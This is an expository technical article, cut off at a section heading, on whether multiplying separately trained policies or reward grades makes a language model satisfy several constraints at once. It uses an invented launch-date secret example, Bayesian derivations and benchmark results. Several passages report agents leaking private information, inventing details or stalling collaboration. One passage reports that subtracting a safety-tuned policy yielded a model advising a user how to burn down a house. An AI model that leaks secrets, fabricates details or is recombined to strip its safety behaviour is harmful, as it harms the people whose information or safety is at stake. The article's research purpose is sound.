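# Does multiplying separately learned behavioral constraints produce a policy that satisfies them all?

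## Policies, constraints and the ways of multiplying them

Developers usually want an AI system to meet several requirements in a single answer. A company's assistant, for example, should help the person asking and keep the company's secrets. Each requirement is a constraint, a property that every output should have. A conjunction is the requirement that the same output has all of these properties. A system that is helpful in half of its answers and discreet only in the other half meets each constraint half the time but never meets the conjunction.

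Examples or human judgments are easier to collect for one constraint at a time than for every combination, which is a reason to learn the constraints separately and combine them later. Multiplication is an obvious way to combine them, because an output that does badly on one constraint gets a small factor that lowers the whole product. The joint satisfaction rate, the share of sampled outputs that meet all the constraints, measures how well the method works. How multiplication affects that rate depends on what is multiplied, and researchers use the word "multiplication" for at least three different computations.

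### Policies and the KL penalty

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A language model is a policy that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the product of the successive tokens' probabilities is the probability of the complete text. We write π(y) for the probability of a complete output y, leaving the prompt implicit. The support of a policy is the set of outputs it gives nonzero probability.

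Calculations with policies often produce weights that do not add up to one. Dividing each weight by their sum, the normalizing constant Z, turns them into probabilities. For a language model, that sum runs over every possible text, and Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that computing it is generally intractable. Comparing the probabilities of two outputs does not require Z, because it cancels from their ratio.

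To train a constraint into a model, developers start from a base policy, π0, and a function u that assigns each output a utility. The utility might come from a reward model, which is a second network that imitates human ratings. If training maximises average utility and nothing else, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single output with the highest utility. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they connect it to the loss of fluency and variety that researchers had observed in translation, summarisation and dialogue. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a training cost for moving away from the base policy. Training then maximises

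E[u(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0), where KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π shifts probability onto outputs that are rare under π0. The weight β sets the price of that shift. The policy that maximises the whole expression is

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(u(y)/β),

where ∝ means "equal after division by Z". Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. A short proof appears in the work of Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, who also traces the formula through control theory and reinforcement learning to the fine-tuning of language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

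If two outputs are equally likely under π0 and their utilities differ by 1, the optimal policy makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

The formula has two consequences for combining constraints. First, π* has exactly the same support as π0 when utilities are finite, because an exponential is never zero. Training therefore shifts probability among outputs that the base policy could already produce. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward. Second, training under a KL penalty multiplies the base policy by a factor that depends on utility. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with π0 as the prior and the exponential as the evidence.

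They also describe a stricter version for yes-or-no constraints, such as never producing a curse word. Let b(y) be 1 if the text y is clean and 0 otherwise, and take π0(y)b(y)/Z as the target. Cursing then has probability zero, and the clean texts keep their relative probabilities. With two such constraints, the factor b1(y)b2(y) is 1 only if the output passes both, so multiplication is exactly equivalent to the logical "and". The difficulties start when the factors are learned numbers between 0 and 1. Even if the target is well chosen, a network may fail to match it, and Korbak and colleagues insist on distinguishing that failure from a poor choice of target.

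### Products and averages of distributions

The idea of multiplying whole distributions owes much of its place in machine learning to Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*. Each expert is a model that gives a probability to every possible output, and the combined model multiplies these probabilities output by output and rescales:

p(y) = p1(y) p2(y) … pn(y) / Z.

When the experts are policies, their product is a product policy. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) uses grammar to illustrate the appeal of multiplying experts. One expert could ensure that the tenses in a sentence agree, and another that the verb agrees in number with its subject. Each expert may put a lot of its probability on ungrammatical sentences, provided that different experts put it on different ones.

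The familiar alternative to multiplying the distributions is to average them, which gives a mixture. To sample from an equal mixture of two policies, one tosses a coin to pick a policy and then draws an output from it. Multiplying and averaging can give very different results even when only two outputs are possible.

| | Output X | Output Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Policy 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
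| Average | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.083 | 0.917 |

Policy 2 gives X a very low probability, yet the average still produces X nearly half of the time, while the product produces it about one time in twelve. If Policy 2 gave X a probability of exactly zero, the average would still produce X in 45 percent of samples and the product would never produce it. In the lecture slides *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*, Hinton (2013) describes this as a veto that any expert can cast against any point. Chan and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of supports, where a product places probability only on outputs in the support of every model, while an average places some on every output in the support of at least one. If the supports share no output, Z is zero and the product does not exist.

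An absolute veto requires a probability of exactly zero, however, and language models rarely assign one. Their last layer computes probabilities with exponentials, so every token gets a probability above zero unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones. When a policy gives an output a small probability instead of zero, the other policy can override it by favouring that output strongly enough. Suppose that Policy 1 gave X a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.90, while Policy 2 still gave it 0.01. The product would then choose X about 91 percent of the time. Hinton's slides warn against overconfident experts because a mistaken zero permanently rules out a good output, but overconfidence in favour of a bad output also does damage.

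Some products are designed to tolerate violations. In *Discovering Multiple Constraints that are Frequently Approximately Satisfied*, Hinton and Teh (2001) treat each expert as a single constraint and make a data point's probability proportional to the product of the probabilities of its violations. They give the violations heavy-tailed distributions, so once a point breaks a constraint badly, breaking it further lowers the point's probability only slightly. Tolerating an occasional gross violation is reasonable in a model of natural images, but much less so in a policy that must keep a secret.

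Hinton also gives a slow but correct way to sample from a product. Each expert draws an output independently. If all the outputs agree, the sampler keeps the shared one; otherwise it starts again. For the two policies in the table, the draws agree 10.8 percent of the time, which equals Z, the number used to divide the products (0.108). Z therefore measures overlap, or how much probability the multiplied distributions place on the same outputs. When Z is small, the policies rarely produce the same output, and the product is concentrated on outputs to which at least one of them assigns low probability.

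Products are also sharper than their factors. Multiplying Policy 1 by an exact copy of itself raises the probability of X from 0.90 to about 0.988, even though the copy adds no information. Averaging the two would leave it at 0.90. Policies trained from the same base model share a great deal, and a plain product counts what they share once per policy, so some methods divide out a shared background model.

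Unlike separately learned constraints, Hinton's experts learn together. Joint training pushes them to disagree about outputs that do not occur in the data, so that one expert suppresses what another wrongly favours. Separate training has practical appeal, and *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (Cohen, Simmons and Smith, 2010) lists it among the advantages of products, but it does not encourage this disagreement. If two separately trained policies both favour the same bad output, multiplying them makes that output more prominent. In Hinton's simulations, experts that had specialised separately before joint training were far more likely to get stuck in poor solutions than experts that began vague and learned together.

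### An invented example: the launch date

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company's assistant has a secret launch date in its instructions, and a user asks it to help plan a marketing campaign. The assistant should be helpful and should not disclose the date. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it has only four possible answers.

| Answer | Base probability π0 | Chance that a judge finds it helpful | Chance that a judge finds it non-disclosing |
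|---|---|---|---|
| A: a full plan that includes the date | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| B: a flat refusal | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| C: a useful plan that works for any date | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| D: vague filler | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

C is the intended answer, but the helpfulness constraint alone ranks A first and the non-disclosure constraint alone ranks B first. The base policy also disfavors C, giving it a probability of only 1 in 20 and making the leak twelve times as likely. No entry is zero, so no answer is ruled out completely.

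The base probabilities add up to one because the assistant must give exactly one of the four answers. The judges' columns do not add up to one, because each entry is for a separate yes-or-no question about a single answer, and several answers can be helpful at once.

### Three operations that share a name

A developer could fine-tune one copy of the assistant for helpfulness and another for non-disclosure, then multiply the probabilities that the two copies give to each answer. This is multiplication of trained policies, which applies Hinton's construction to models trained separately. Both factors are distributions over answers, and both were fine-tuned from the same base policy, so the base policy's preference for A is counted twice in the product unless the developer removes one instance of it.

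A developer could instead leave the base policy unchanged and multiply it by the judges' two columns, so that an answer's weight is π0(y) times its chance of being helpful times its chance of being non-disclosing. The base policy now enters only once. The other two factors are not distributions over answers, but they don't need to be, because a factor only has to be positive (Hinton, 2002). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, arrive at this product by asking for samples from the base policy conditional on the output being "good" in every respect, where "good" means better than a chosen reference answer. Multiplying the separate chances gives the chance of passing on all counts only if the judgments are independent of one another for a given prompt and answer. Wang and colleagues state this as an assumption and say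 that the combined chance cannot be determined from the separate reward models without it.

KL-penalized training can aim at the same target. If β = 1 and the utility u(y) is the logarithm of the chance that y is good, the exponential undoes the logarithm and π* becomes π0(y) times that chance. For several constraints, the utility is the sum of the logarithms. Wang and colleagues compare this with adding the raw outputs of the reward models, which are log-odds. Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding log-odds scores the two equally, because the second response's near-perfect result on one property makes up for its failing result on the other. Multiplying the chances scores the balanced response about 1.8 times as high.

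The remaining operation is to multiply grades inside a reward. A grade is a number from 0 to 1 that a reward model gives an output for one constraint, and the product of the grades is the utility used in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a reward that multiplies grades for safety and helpfulness. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains language models to classify content as safe or unsafe, and its reward multiplies four grades, for format, label, length and the description of the user's intent. A wrong label reduces the reward to zero, while a badly described intent multiplies it by 0.1. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a judge's grade for safety or helpfulness by a format grade of 0 or 1, so a garbled answer gets a reward of zero even if it is safe.

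The argument for multiplying grades is that an average can stay high even when one constraint fails completely. Four grades of 1, 1, 1 and 0 average 0.75, but their product is 0. *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026), which trains image generators on the mean of many yes-or-no checks, acknowledges that high marks on other checks can partly compensate for failing a critical one. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) raises the same objection to adding rewards. Multiplying reduces this compensation but doesn't eliminate it, since grades of 0.9 and 0.2 have the same product, 0.18, as grades of 0.4 and 0.45. *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (2026) reports that a weighted geometric mean has the same weakness because it is also a product.

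Multiplying the grades also doesn't rule out an output that scores zero on one of them, because the product is a utility and so appears in the exponent. The trained policy is proportional to π0(y) exp(g1(y)g2(y)/β), where g1 and g2 are the two grades. An output whose grades multiply to zero gets the factor exp(0) = 1, so its base probability still counts in full. An output with perfect grades gains on it only by a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 1 that factor is about 2.7, as before, which is too small to make the perfect output more likely than a zero-scoring one that the base policy favors twelve to one.

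## What counts as satisfying both constraints

Whether multiplying policies works depends on the goal, and "satisfying both constraints" can describe at least three. A developer may want as many answers as possible to meet both constraints. Or the developer may want to keep the base policy's habits and discard only the answers that fail a constraint, which amounts to conditioning the base policy on success. In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) propose a third goal, projective composition, in which the combined distribution matches each source distribution in the one feature that source is there to control, such as the helpfulness of one trained policy and the discretion of another. In the launch-date example, these goals require three different distributions over the four answers, and simply multiplying the two trained policies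 produces none of them.

### A high joint satisfaction rate

The joint satisfaction rate is the easiest of these goals to measure. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured it for pairs of AI agents that had to produce something together, such as a schedule, while each kept some of its owner's information private. The benchmark excluded scenarios in which the privacy constraints made the task impossible. A run counted as a joint success only if the agents met every task requirement and every privacy constraint. Two copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, completed the task in 76 percent of 100 scenarios, protected privacy in 73 percent and did both in 56 percent.

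The separate rates do not determine the joint rate. If 76 percent of runs complete the task and 73 percent protect privacy, the share that do both could be anywhere from 49 percent, if no run fails on both counts, to 73 percent, if every run that protects privacy also completes the task. If the two outcomes were independent, it would be about 55 percent, close to what GPT-5.1 achieved. Two copies of Qwen-3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, completed 42 percent of the tasks and protected privacy in 68 percent. If these outcomes were independent, the joint rate would have been 29 percent, but it was 15 percent, so they protected privacy in only about a third of the tasks they completed.

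A high joint rate is also an incomplete goal. If the two judges' verdicts in the launch-date example are independent, answer C (the useful plan that works for any date) passes both with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. No policy has a higher joint rate than one that always gives C. But that policy gives every user the same text, which is the collapse the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

### The base policy conditioned on both constraints

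Conditioning keeps more of the base policy. A developer could do it by brute force, repeatedly drawing an answer from the base policy and keeping it only if both judges approve. In the example, both judges approve about one draw in eleven. Of the approved answers, 43 percent are C, 30 percent are the vague filler D, 14 percent are the refusal B and 13 percent are the leaking plan A.

A survives that often because the judges make mistakes. The non-disclosure judge passes a leak only 2 percent of the time, but the base policy produces A twelve times as often as C. A fresh pair of judges would approve only about 42 percent of the surviving answers on both constraints. If the judges made no mistakes, every surviving answer would meet both constraints.

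Multiplication offers a way to reach the same distribution from separately trained policies. Write p(x) for the base policy's probability of an output x, and c1 and c2 for the events that x meets each constraint. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | c1, c2) ∝ p(x) p(c1, c2 | x).

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, now assume that c1 and c2 are conditionally independent given x, so that p(c1, c2 | x) = p(c1 | x) p(c2 | x). By Bayes' rule again, each p(ci | x) is proportional to p(x | ci) / p(x). Substituting both gives

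p(x | c1, c2) ∝ p(x) · [p(x | c1) / p(x)] · [p(x | c2) / p(x)] = p(x | c1) p(x | c2) / p(x).

Wang and colleagues make the same assumption about reward models. It allows helpful answers to leak more often than unhelpful ones, and it holds automatically if the output alone determines whether each constraint is met, as it does when the constraint is that a text contain a date.

The formula also needs accurate versions of the separate distributions, which training doesn't always produce. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *COIND*, tested this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing random noise step by step. They trained it on handwritten digits in different colors, then requested a particular digit in a particular color in two ways, by conditioning on both attributes directly and by using the formula to combine the separately conditioned distributions. A classifier checked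 whether each image had both attributes.

| Training images | Both correct, conditioned directly | Both correct, using the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Every pairing equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| Every pairing present, some rarer | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some pairings missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

A digit's identity doesn't determine its color, but the model learned the accidental pairings in its training data as if they were real dependencies. Gaudi and colleagues address this by adding a training penalty for departures from independence. For policies, the middle row is the worrying one because the model had seen every combination and could produce nearly all of them on direct request, yet the formula still failed about one time in seven.

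### Counting the base policy twice

Leaving out the division by p(x) gives the plain product of the two trained policies. In the launch-date example, suppose training worked perfectly, so each trained policy is the base policy conditioned on one judge's approval.

| Answer | Trained for helpfulness | Trained for non-disclosure | Plain product | Product divided by π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plan with the date | 0.874 | 0.030 | 0.471 | 0.128 |
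| B: refusal | 0.019 | 0.623 | 0.213 | 0.139 |
| C: plan for any date | 0.061 | 0.120 | 0.131 | 0.428 |
| D: vague filler | 0.046 | 0.227 | 0.186 | 0.304 |

The plain product leaks the date (answer A) 47 percent of the time and gives the intended answer (C) 13 percent of the time. Dividing by the base policy almost reverses those figures. The two judges together favor C over A by a factor of 40, while the base policy makes A 12 times as likely as C. The plain product counts the base policy twice, so its ratio of C to A is 40/144, or about 0.28 to 1. Dividing removes one of those counts and raises the ratio to 40/12, or about 3.3 to 1. The joint satisfaction rate rises from about 17 percent to about 42 percent.

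Double counting is harmful here because the base policy favors the leak. If the base policy's probabilities for A and C were swapped, the plain product would choose C 98 percent of the time and the corrected product 92 percent. The plain product can therefore have the higher joint satisfaction rate when the base policy already behaves well, but it still does not match the conditional distribution.

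### Outputs that a source distribution excludes

Conditioning can only select among outputs the base distribution already produces. Bradley and colleagues show why this matters with two image models. One always draws a single object in the lower-left corner of an empty scene, and the other always draws one in the upper-right corner. The goal is an image with both objects.

The plain product p1(x)p2(x) cannot produce a two-object image, because the lower-left model assigns zero probability to any image with an object in the upper-right corner. The conditional formula has the same factors in its numerator, so it fails too. If every training image contains one object, no image satisfies both "an object in the lower left" and "an object in the upper right", so p(x | c1, c2) conditions on something that never happens, even though each condition is sensible on its own.

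The assistant's base policy does produce C, so conditioning is a coherent goal for the assistant. But it is a limited goal if the base policy produces the answer a developer wants so rarely that selection hardly ever yields it.

### Projective composition

Bradley and colleagues define success for the two-object image by what each source distribution should contribute. For each source pi, they choose a function Πi that extracts a feature of the output, such as the pixels around one corner. A distribution p̂ is a projective composition if, for every i, the feature Πi(x) has the same distribution when x comes from p̂ as when x comes from pi. In the example, the lower-left corner should look as it does in the first model's images and the upper-right corner as it does in the second's, but the whole image need not come from either model.

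The definition is a test, and it supplies no method for constructing p̂. Several distributions may pass for the same sources and features, or none may. To build a candidate, Bradley and colleagues study the composition operator

C[pb, p1, …, pk](x) = (1/Z) pb(x) ∏i [pi(x) / pb(x)].

Here pb is the shared background model. If pb is the unconditional distribution, which covers everything the model learned to draw, the operator is the same as the conditional formula. In the corner example, the alternative is a background of empty scenes.

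A version with only two pixels, one for each corner, shows how much the choice matters. Let 0 mean empty and 1 mean that an object is present, and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every image. The sources become bell curves centered on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the empty background becomes one centered on (0, 0). The plain product peaks at (½, ½), with a half-bright ghost in each corner. Dividing by the unconditional distribution, an equal mixture of the two sources, also gives a peak at (½, ½). Dividing by the empty background changes the exponent to

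−[(x1 − 1)² + x2² + x1² + (x2 − 1)² − x1² − x2²] / 2σ² = −[(x1 − 1)² + (x2 − 1)²] / 2σ²,

which is a bell curve centered on (1, 1), with both objects at full brightness.

Without the Gaussian noise, the sources and the background would all give a two-object image a probability of zero, and the operator would yield 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. The noise makes every density positive, so the ratios are defined.

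Bradley and colleagues find that, in general, with n objects the unconditional background leaves each one at 1/n of its proper brightness. Their object-placement experiments fail in a similar way. The unconditional background is much less harmful when training images are cluttered. If each of n positions contains an object independently with probability q, the mean squared relative difference between the unconditional distribution and the right background is (1 − q)/(nq), which shrinks toward zero as n grows. Bradley and colleagues suggest this helps explain why the conditional formula often works with ordinary text-to-image models, whose training images contain many different things.

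### When the composition operator is correct

The operator succeeds if each source changes its own part of the output and leaves the rest alone. Split the coordinates of x, such as pixels, into non-overlapping sets Mb, M1, …, Mk, and write x[M] for the part of x in the set M. The distributions are factorized conditionals if

- under each pi, the part x[Mi] is independent of everything outside Mi;
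- under pb, the parts x[Mb], x[M1], …, x[Mk] are mutually independent;
- outside Mi, the distributions pi and pb agree.

One can then sample from pi by drawing an output from the background and overwriting the part Mi. A sofa and a painting on the wall above it come close to this, but a sofa and a coffee table do not, because both take up floor space in the same area.

Under these conditions the operator gives a projective composition, and the proof takes two lines. Everything outside Mi has the same probability under pi and pb, so it cancels from their ratio:

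pi(x) / pb(x) = pi(x[Mi]) / pb(x[Mi]).

The background itself factors into pb(x[Mb]) ∏i pb(x[Mi]). Multiplying it by the ratios cancels each pb(x[Mi]) and leaves

C[pb, p1, …, pk](x) = pb(x[Mb]) ∏i pi(x[Mi]).

Each part Mi now has exactly the distribution that its source gives it, and the remaining part comes from the background.

The theorem also covers sampling from diffusion models. These models learn the gradient of the log-density at every noise level and follow it from pure noise to a finished image. Taking logarithms turns the operator's products and ratios into sums and differences, so a sampler can add and subtract the models' gradients. Because the noise is independent for each coordinate, factorized conditionals remain factorized at every noise level, and the combined gradients lead to the correct distribution. Sampling doesn't require identifying which coordinates belong to which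 source. In *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) prove a version for text, in which token positions replace pixels and the models share a support.

### When the features are unknown

"In the style of an oil painting" affects every pixel, and "discloses the date" does not correspond to a fixed set of words. Bradley and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to features that may be hidden. If some smooth, invertible map takes outputs to features, and the distributions are factorized conditionals when expressed in those features, then applying the operator to the original outputs gives a projective composition in the features. This holds even if the map is unknown.

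Changing coordinates multiplies every density at a point by the same factor J, which measures how much the map stretches space there. For two sources, the operator's result is multiplied by J·J/J = J, as a density should be, so composing before or after the change of coordinates gives the same result. The plain product is multiplied by J², so its result depends on the coordinates used.

The extension guarantees a correct composed distribution but not a way to sample from it. Adding density gradients still works if the map is a rotation or reflection, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. With other maps, composing the distributions and then adding noise generally gives a different result from adding noise first and then composing. Bradley and colleagues also construct sources that change gradually as the noise decreases while their composition changes arbitrarily fast, which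 can cause samplers that rely on small steps to fail.

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows how large the error can be. Multiplying the square roots of two bell curves centered on zero, with variances 0.1 and 10, should give a distribution with a variance of about 0.2. A standard deterministic diffusion sampler that averages the two exact density gradients produces a variance of 1 instead. Because the gradients contain no learning error, the discrepancy comes entirely from the sampling.

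It is also hard to tell whether suitable features exist. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, notes that no efficient test can establish independence between high-dimensional variables. She offers a necessary condition instead. At the highest noise level, the average shifts that different conditions cause in the feature-space gradients must be perpendicular. As a practical check, she compared internal activations of the image generator SDXL for animals, art styles, foods and accessories. Average cosine similarities were 0.27 to 0.33 between concepts from different categories and 0.41 to 0.47 between concepts in the same category. Perpendicular shifts would give zero, so the categories are only partly separate, and even a result of zero would not prove that the theorem applies.

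### Whether helpfulness and non-disclosure separate

Helpfulness and non-disclosure sound like different features, since helpfulness is about what an answer does for the user and non-disclosure is about what it reveals. In the launch-date example, one could represent helpfulness by whether the answer contains a usable plan (A and C do) and non-disclosure by whether it contains the date (only A does).

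The trained policies then violate the conditions badly. Under the base policy, 92 percent of the plans contain the date and none of the other answers do, so the features are far from independent. Training for helpfulness should leave the disclosure rate unchanged, but it raises the rate from 60 to 87 percent. Training for non-disclosure should leave the share of plans unchanged, but it cuts the share from 65 to 15 percent, mostly by moving probability to refusals and filler.

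As a result, the product divided by π0 is not a projective composition. Its responses contain a plan 56 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the policy trained for helpfulness, and disclose the date 13 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the policy trained for non-disclosure. A projective composition does exist, and it would give C about 90 percent of the time, A about 3 percent, and B or D the rest of the time. Its joint satisfaction rate would be about 70 percent.

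Full independence is more than the operator needs in order to combine two changes sensibly. Soiffer and colleagues show that factorized conditionals are a special case of separate causal mechanisms. Let x1 be an earlier choice and x2 a later one that may depend on it, so that the background is pb(x1) pb(x2 | x1). If one source changes only how x1 arises and the other changes only how x2 follows from x1, the operator gives

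p1(x1) p2(x2 | x1),

which combines both changes. The overall distribution of x2 may differ from the one under p2, because x1 has changed, so this is not always a projective composition in the strict sense.

For the assistant, x1 could be whether to write a plan and x2 whether to mention the date in it. The policy trained for helpfulness nearly fits this pattern, since the date appears in 93 percent of its plans and 92 percent of the base policy's. The policy trained for non-disclosure does not, because it mostly avoids leaks by not writing plans. If the developer replaced it with a policy that still wrote plans 65 percent of the time but mentioned the date in only 3 percent of them, the same operator would give C 89 percent of the time and A 3 percent. The result therefore depends on what the non-disclosure policy does instead of leaking, as well as on how rarely it leaks.

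There is some evidence that real systems can learn to withhold a secret and still do the work. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a thesis, reports that training on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while preserving task performance. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 5,873 office tasks that AI agents can complete without telling anyone a secret they should not know. They also designed a planning stage in which the agent works out who would learn what from each message before sending it. This raised the share of task sequences without a detected leak by 22 to 55 percentage points across six models and preserved most of the agents' usefulness. Instructing the agents to protect privacy, without the planning stage, changed the share of leak-free steps by at most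 3.2 points.

In an earlier pilot by Staab and colleagues, 67 of an agent's 87 leaks occurred on steps where it completed the task. One agent, asked to schedule a termination meeting, revealed a covert investigation to the employee concerned. Removing leaks like that should not make an agent less helpful, because they contribute nothing to the task.

Other leaks are harder to separate from the helpful parts of an answer. Staab and colleagues describe cases in which an agent never states the secret but includes enough context for the recipient to deduce it. For example, a marketing plan might omit the launch date but schedule advertising for the second week of May. Whether the plan reveals the date depends on everything in it and on what the reader already knows, so no single part of the answer can be identified as the leak.

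Pressure to protect a secret can also directly make an agent less helpful. Park and colleagues found that in about 35 percent of sampled runs, agents were so vague that the collaboration stalled. They attribute 41 percent of the sampled task failures to agents inventing details to replace the ones they had to protect.

The features conflict completely when the user asks for the secret itself. If the user asks "When is the launch?", the helpful answer is the date. A policy trained for helpfulness might disclose it 90 percent of the time and a policy trained for non-disclosure 3 percent. No distribution can match both figures, so no projective composition exists. *MAGPIE* (2025) tests similar situations in 200 tasks where private information is essential to the solution. Even when explicitly instructed not to disclose it, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1 percent of the sensitive information and Gemini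 2.5 Pro up to 50.7 percent, and the agents still often failed to complete the task.

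## Multiplying trained policies adds their rewards

Developers rarely condition a policy on a judge's approval directly. They train it to earn a reward under a KL penalty, and the reward can be any number. If a developer trains one policy per constraint this way, a suitably weighted product of the policies equals the policy that training on the weighted sum of the rewards would produce. Multiplying the policies therefore requires every constraint to hold only if adding the rewards does, and adding the rewards from ordinary reward models does not.

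### From a product of policies to a sum of rewards

Let r1 and r2 be the rewards for two constraints. Suppose that training starts from the same base policy each time, uses the same KL weight β and reaches the optimum. The first trained policy is then

π1(y) = π0(y) exp(r1(y)/β) / Z1,

and π2 has the same form. Dividing by the base policy isolates the reward:

exp(r1(y)/β) = Z1 · π1(y)/π0(y).

Now suppose that the developer wants the optimal policy for the combined reward w1r1 + w2r2, where w1 and w2 are weights. The same formula gives

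π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r1(y)/β)^w1 · exp(r2(y)/β)^w2.

Substituting for the two exponentials brings in Z1 and Z2, but these are the same for every output, so they disappear when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. What remains is

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 − w1 − w2) · π1(y)^w1 · π2(y)^w2.

The rewards have dropped out of the formula, so the developer needs only the policies. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove this for any number of rewards in an appendix. They focus on the case of one reward, where mixing the trained policy with the base policy imitates training with a different β. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned the case of several rewards into a practical method called multi-objective decoding and extended the mathematics to penalties other than KL.

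When both weights are 1, the formula becomes π1π2/π0. The plain product π1π2 has an extra factor of π0, which acts as a third reward, β log π0(y), and favors outputs the base policy already tended to produce.

### Weights that sum to one

If the two trained policies each get a weight of one half as an exponent, there is no need to divide by the base policy π0. Each contributes π0 to the power one half, so their product contains π0 exactly once. Shi and colleagues use weights that sum to one and treat them as a user's preferences among the objectives.

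However, the combined reward is an average instead of a sum, so each constraint has less influence. In the launch-date example, suppose β = 1 and each reward is the logarithm of the chance that the judge approves.

| Answer | Weights of 1 each | Weights of ½ each |
|---|---|---|
| A: plan with the date | 13% | 35% |
| B: refusal | 14% | 24% |
| C: plan for any date | 43% | 19% |
| D: vague filler | 30% | 22% |
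| Joint satisfaction rate | 42% | 22% |

Halving the weights reduces the judges' 40-to-1 preference for C over A to its square root, about 6.3 to 1, which is too small to offset the higher probability the base policy gives A. With n equally weighted constraints, each gets a weight of 1/n, so adding one weakens all the others. This is equivalent to training on the full sum of the rewards with a KL penalty n times as large.

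A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the weights at 1 and dividing by the base policy. The developer can instead train each of the two policies with half the intended β, so that halving the weights afterward restores the intended strength.

### Multi-objective decoding in practice

To test their method, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a public set of dialogues from Anthropic. They then used reinforcement learning to train three copies, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and combined them one token at a time. This only approximates the product over whole answers. Three public reward models supplied the training rewards and also rated the answers to 2,000 test prompts.

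| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humor) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.60 | −0.84 | −0.04 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| ⅓ each | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −0.65 | 1.42 | 0.74 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |

Changing the weights shifts the balance between the objectives, but the combined policies score lower on each objective than the policy trained for it. With equal weights, helpfulness is 0.15, against 1.91 for the policy trained for it, and harmlessness is 0.50, against 1.62. The three rewards average 0.44, which is 12.8 percent better than the 0.39 that Shi and colleagues got by averaging the models' parameters. Yet the policy trained for humor alone averages 0.66 on the same three rewards. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the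 optimal policy maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, not reward alone. The equal-weight product may score low partly because each reward in it has only a third of its original strength.

These figures are also averages over many answers, so they cannot show the joint satisfaction rate, which is how often a single answer was both helpful and harmless.

Shi and colleagues also combined three models tuned for coding, safety and general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination solved 45 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with 42 percent for the coding model alone, and cut toxic outputs from 5 percent to 0.58 percent. With equal weights, toxicity fell to 0.01 percent, but the combination solved only 22 percent of the problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. The coding model had learned from examples rather than a reward, so the identity describes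 this case only loosely.

The formula can also subtract a reward. Shi and colleagues trained one policy on preferences for better answers and another on preferences for safer ones, then gave the safer policy a negative weight. As that weight went from 0 to −4, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the combined policy recommended accelerants to a user who wanted to burn down a house. The contrast between the two policies was enough to produce a harmful one, though neither had been trained to be harmful.

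Real training never reaches the optimum exactly, and Shi and colleagues bound the damage. Let p_i be the optimal policy for reward i and π_i the policy that training produced. Suppose their log-probabilities differ by at most L on every output, and that neither is further than C from the base policy, as measured by KL(π0‖·). The product of the π_i then falls short of the best achievable value of reward minus KL penalty by at most

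2 · exp(C) · L.

Shi and colleagues argue that C is small because the KL penalty and early stopping keep trained policies near the base. The bound is reassuring only if C is small, since it multiplies L by 5.4 when C = 1 and by 40 when C = 3. L can also be large for long texts. An error of 0.01 in each token's log-probability adds up to 2 over 200 tokens if all the errors have the same sign.

### The same identity in diffusion models

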